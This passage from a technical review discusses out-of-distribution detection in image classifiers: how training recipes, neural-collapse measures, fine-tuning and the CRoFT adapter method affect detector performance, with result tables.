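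Accuracy predicts detection poorly above that point because training recipes with similar accuracy differ so much in detection. A network trained with AugMix, which blends altered versions of one image, had an accuracy of 77.6% and a mean AUROC of 89.7% across the detectors. One trained with CutMix, which pastes patches of one image into another and mixes their labels, had an accuracy of 78.6% and a mean AUROC of 79.7%.

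Krumpl and colleagues then found that the kind of OOD data accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of network and detector accounted for 21%, far more than the network or the detector alone. ReAct, for example, did best with the original training recipe because newer recipes change the activations it clips. GRAM, which uses correlations among features from many layers, lost only 1.7 points on average.

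The main analysis doesn't measure collapse, but it bears on the supposed trade-off. Sariyildiz and colleagues list CutMix among the techniques that raise ImageNet accuracy but make features less transferable. If a recipe that hurts transfer also hurts detection, the two goals can suffer together. One feature space may also serve both. Krumpl and colleagues included a ResNet-50 whose encoder was trained without labels using DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, before a head was trained on top. Its average FPR95 was about 40%, compared with 42% for the original recipe, and Sariyildiz and colleagues count DINO among the best ResNet-50 networks for transfer. However, the FPR95 average includes easy cases such as handwritten digits and may hide weaker results on classes similar to the training classes.

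*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) measured collapse while comparing 22 detectors on VGG-13 networks and fine-tuned vision transformers, with four small-image datasets as the familiar data. The detectors tended to rank similarly on networks with similar collapse measures (correlations of 0.37 to 0.70). When features were tightly collapsed and aligned with the classifier head, scores that compare a feature with the class means or decision boundaries did well. When collapse was weaker, scores based on gradients or on the part of a feature outside the main directions of the feature space did better. The angles between the head's weight vectors tracked the rankings more closely than any other collapse measure, including NC1.

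They then trained a simple model that uses eight collapse measures to recommend a shortlist of detectors, with no OOD data from the network in question. They fitted it on VGG-13 networks and applied it to ResNet-18 networks. The table shows how far the best detector on the shortlist fell short of the best of all 22. The gap is in AUGRC, an error measure that counts both unfamiliar and misclassified images that a detector accepts, so lower is better.

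| Choice of detector | Near | Mid | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single fixed detector | 2.08 | 3.56 | 2.57 |
| Random shortlist of the same size | 1.46 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| Shortlist from collapse measures | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier highlight improvements of 55% to 80% over the fixed detector. Much of that gain comes from having about eight detectors to choose from, since a random shortlist also beats the fixed detector by a wide margin. Against the random shortlist, the collapse measures cut the shortfall by about 36% for near and mid datasets and 65% for far ones. A user would still need a way to find the best detector on the list. On 47 ImageNet networks and on the fine-tuned transformers, a random shortlist did about as well as one chosen with the collapse measures. So the collapse measures did predict which detectors work, but they did so reliably only between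 closely related convolutional networks.

The same study tightens the detector's features without retraining by projecting each one onto the main directions of the training features before computing the score. In the convolutional networks, this improved the Mahalanobis score in 50 of 64 comparisons. The original features stay available for a linear probe, so the projection shouldn't hurt transfer, although the study measured only detection.

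### Fine-tuning pretrained models

Many engineers now start from a pretrained model, whose features already carry much more information than the new classes require. Fine-tuning can damage these features. Suppose the feature of an input $x$ is $Bx$ and the head is a vector $v$. For one training image, the gradient with respect to $B$ is a multiple of $v x^\top$, so apart from weight decay, training changes only how $B$ responds to directions that occur in the training images. An image with something new in it then gets a mixture of updated and outdated features, but the head was trained only on the updated ones. Hong Yang's group saw harm of this general kind when fine-tuning DINOv2 made it worse at detecting inputs from other domains.

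Fine-tuning need not produce strong collapse. In Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's experiments, the mismatch between the classifier head and the class means, which is smaller when collapse is stronger, was 0.85 to 1.27 for fine-tuned transformers and 0.03 to 0.13 for VGG-13 networks. Scores based on the residual were among the best detectors for the transformers at every distance, which suggests that their features keep useful variation outside the class subspace.

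*CRoFT* (2024) avoids most of the damage by training only two linear layers, called adapters, one on top of CLIP's image features and one on its text features. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{E} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_c + \lambda_2\left(\mathcal{L}_e(z) + \mathcal{L}_e(z^c)\right)$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the classification error on the training images and $z$ their features. The features $z^c$ are artificial ones that an adversarial procedure shifts to imitate a change in style or setting. The term $\mathcal{L}_c$ trains the model on these shifted features, and the $\mathcal{L}_e$ terms regularize the energy score on both kinds.

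With a CLIP ViT-B/16, this lowered FPR95 on new classes by 25.3% in the best case, compared with unmodified CLIP. Accuracy on changed images of the known classes was comparable to or better than that of competing fine-tuning methods. The method was designed for and tested on both detection and covariate-shift generalization, but not novel-class transfer. For new classes, an engineer could still train a probe on CLIP's original features below the adapters, but that would again mean using two feature spaces.

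### Which goals the researchers measured

| Approach | Effect on within-class spread | Goals measured |
|---|---|---|
| Trainable projector, discarded later | Wider in the encoder | Transfer |
| Contrastive loss with controlled spread | Set by a weight in the loss | Transfer to subclasses, robustness |
| Variance and covariance penalties | Wider if the layer has room beyond the class means | Aimed at transfer |
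| Optimizer and weight decay | Tighter with more weight decay | Neither |
| 56 training recipes for ResNet-50 | Not compared | Detection |
| Filtering features before scoring | Tighter for the detector only | Detection |
| CRoFT | No direct control | Detection, changed images |

Hong Yang's group also tested their teacher-guided training only on detection. The entropy penalty is the exception, because Harun and colleagues report both detection and generalization errors at the encoder of their VGG17. The penalty reduced each error by only about three points in single training runs, and the detector still accepted most unfamiliar images.
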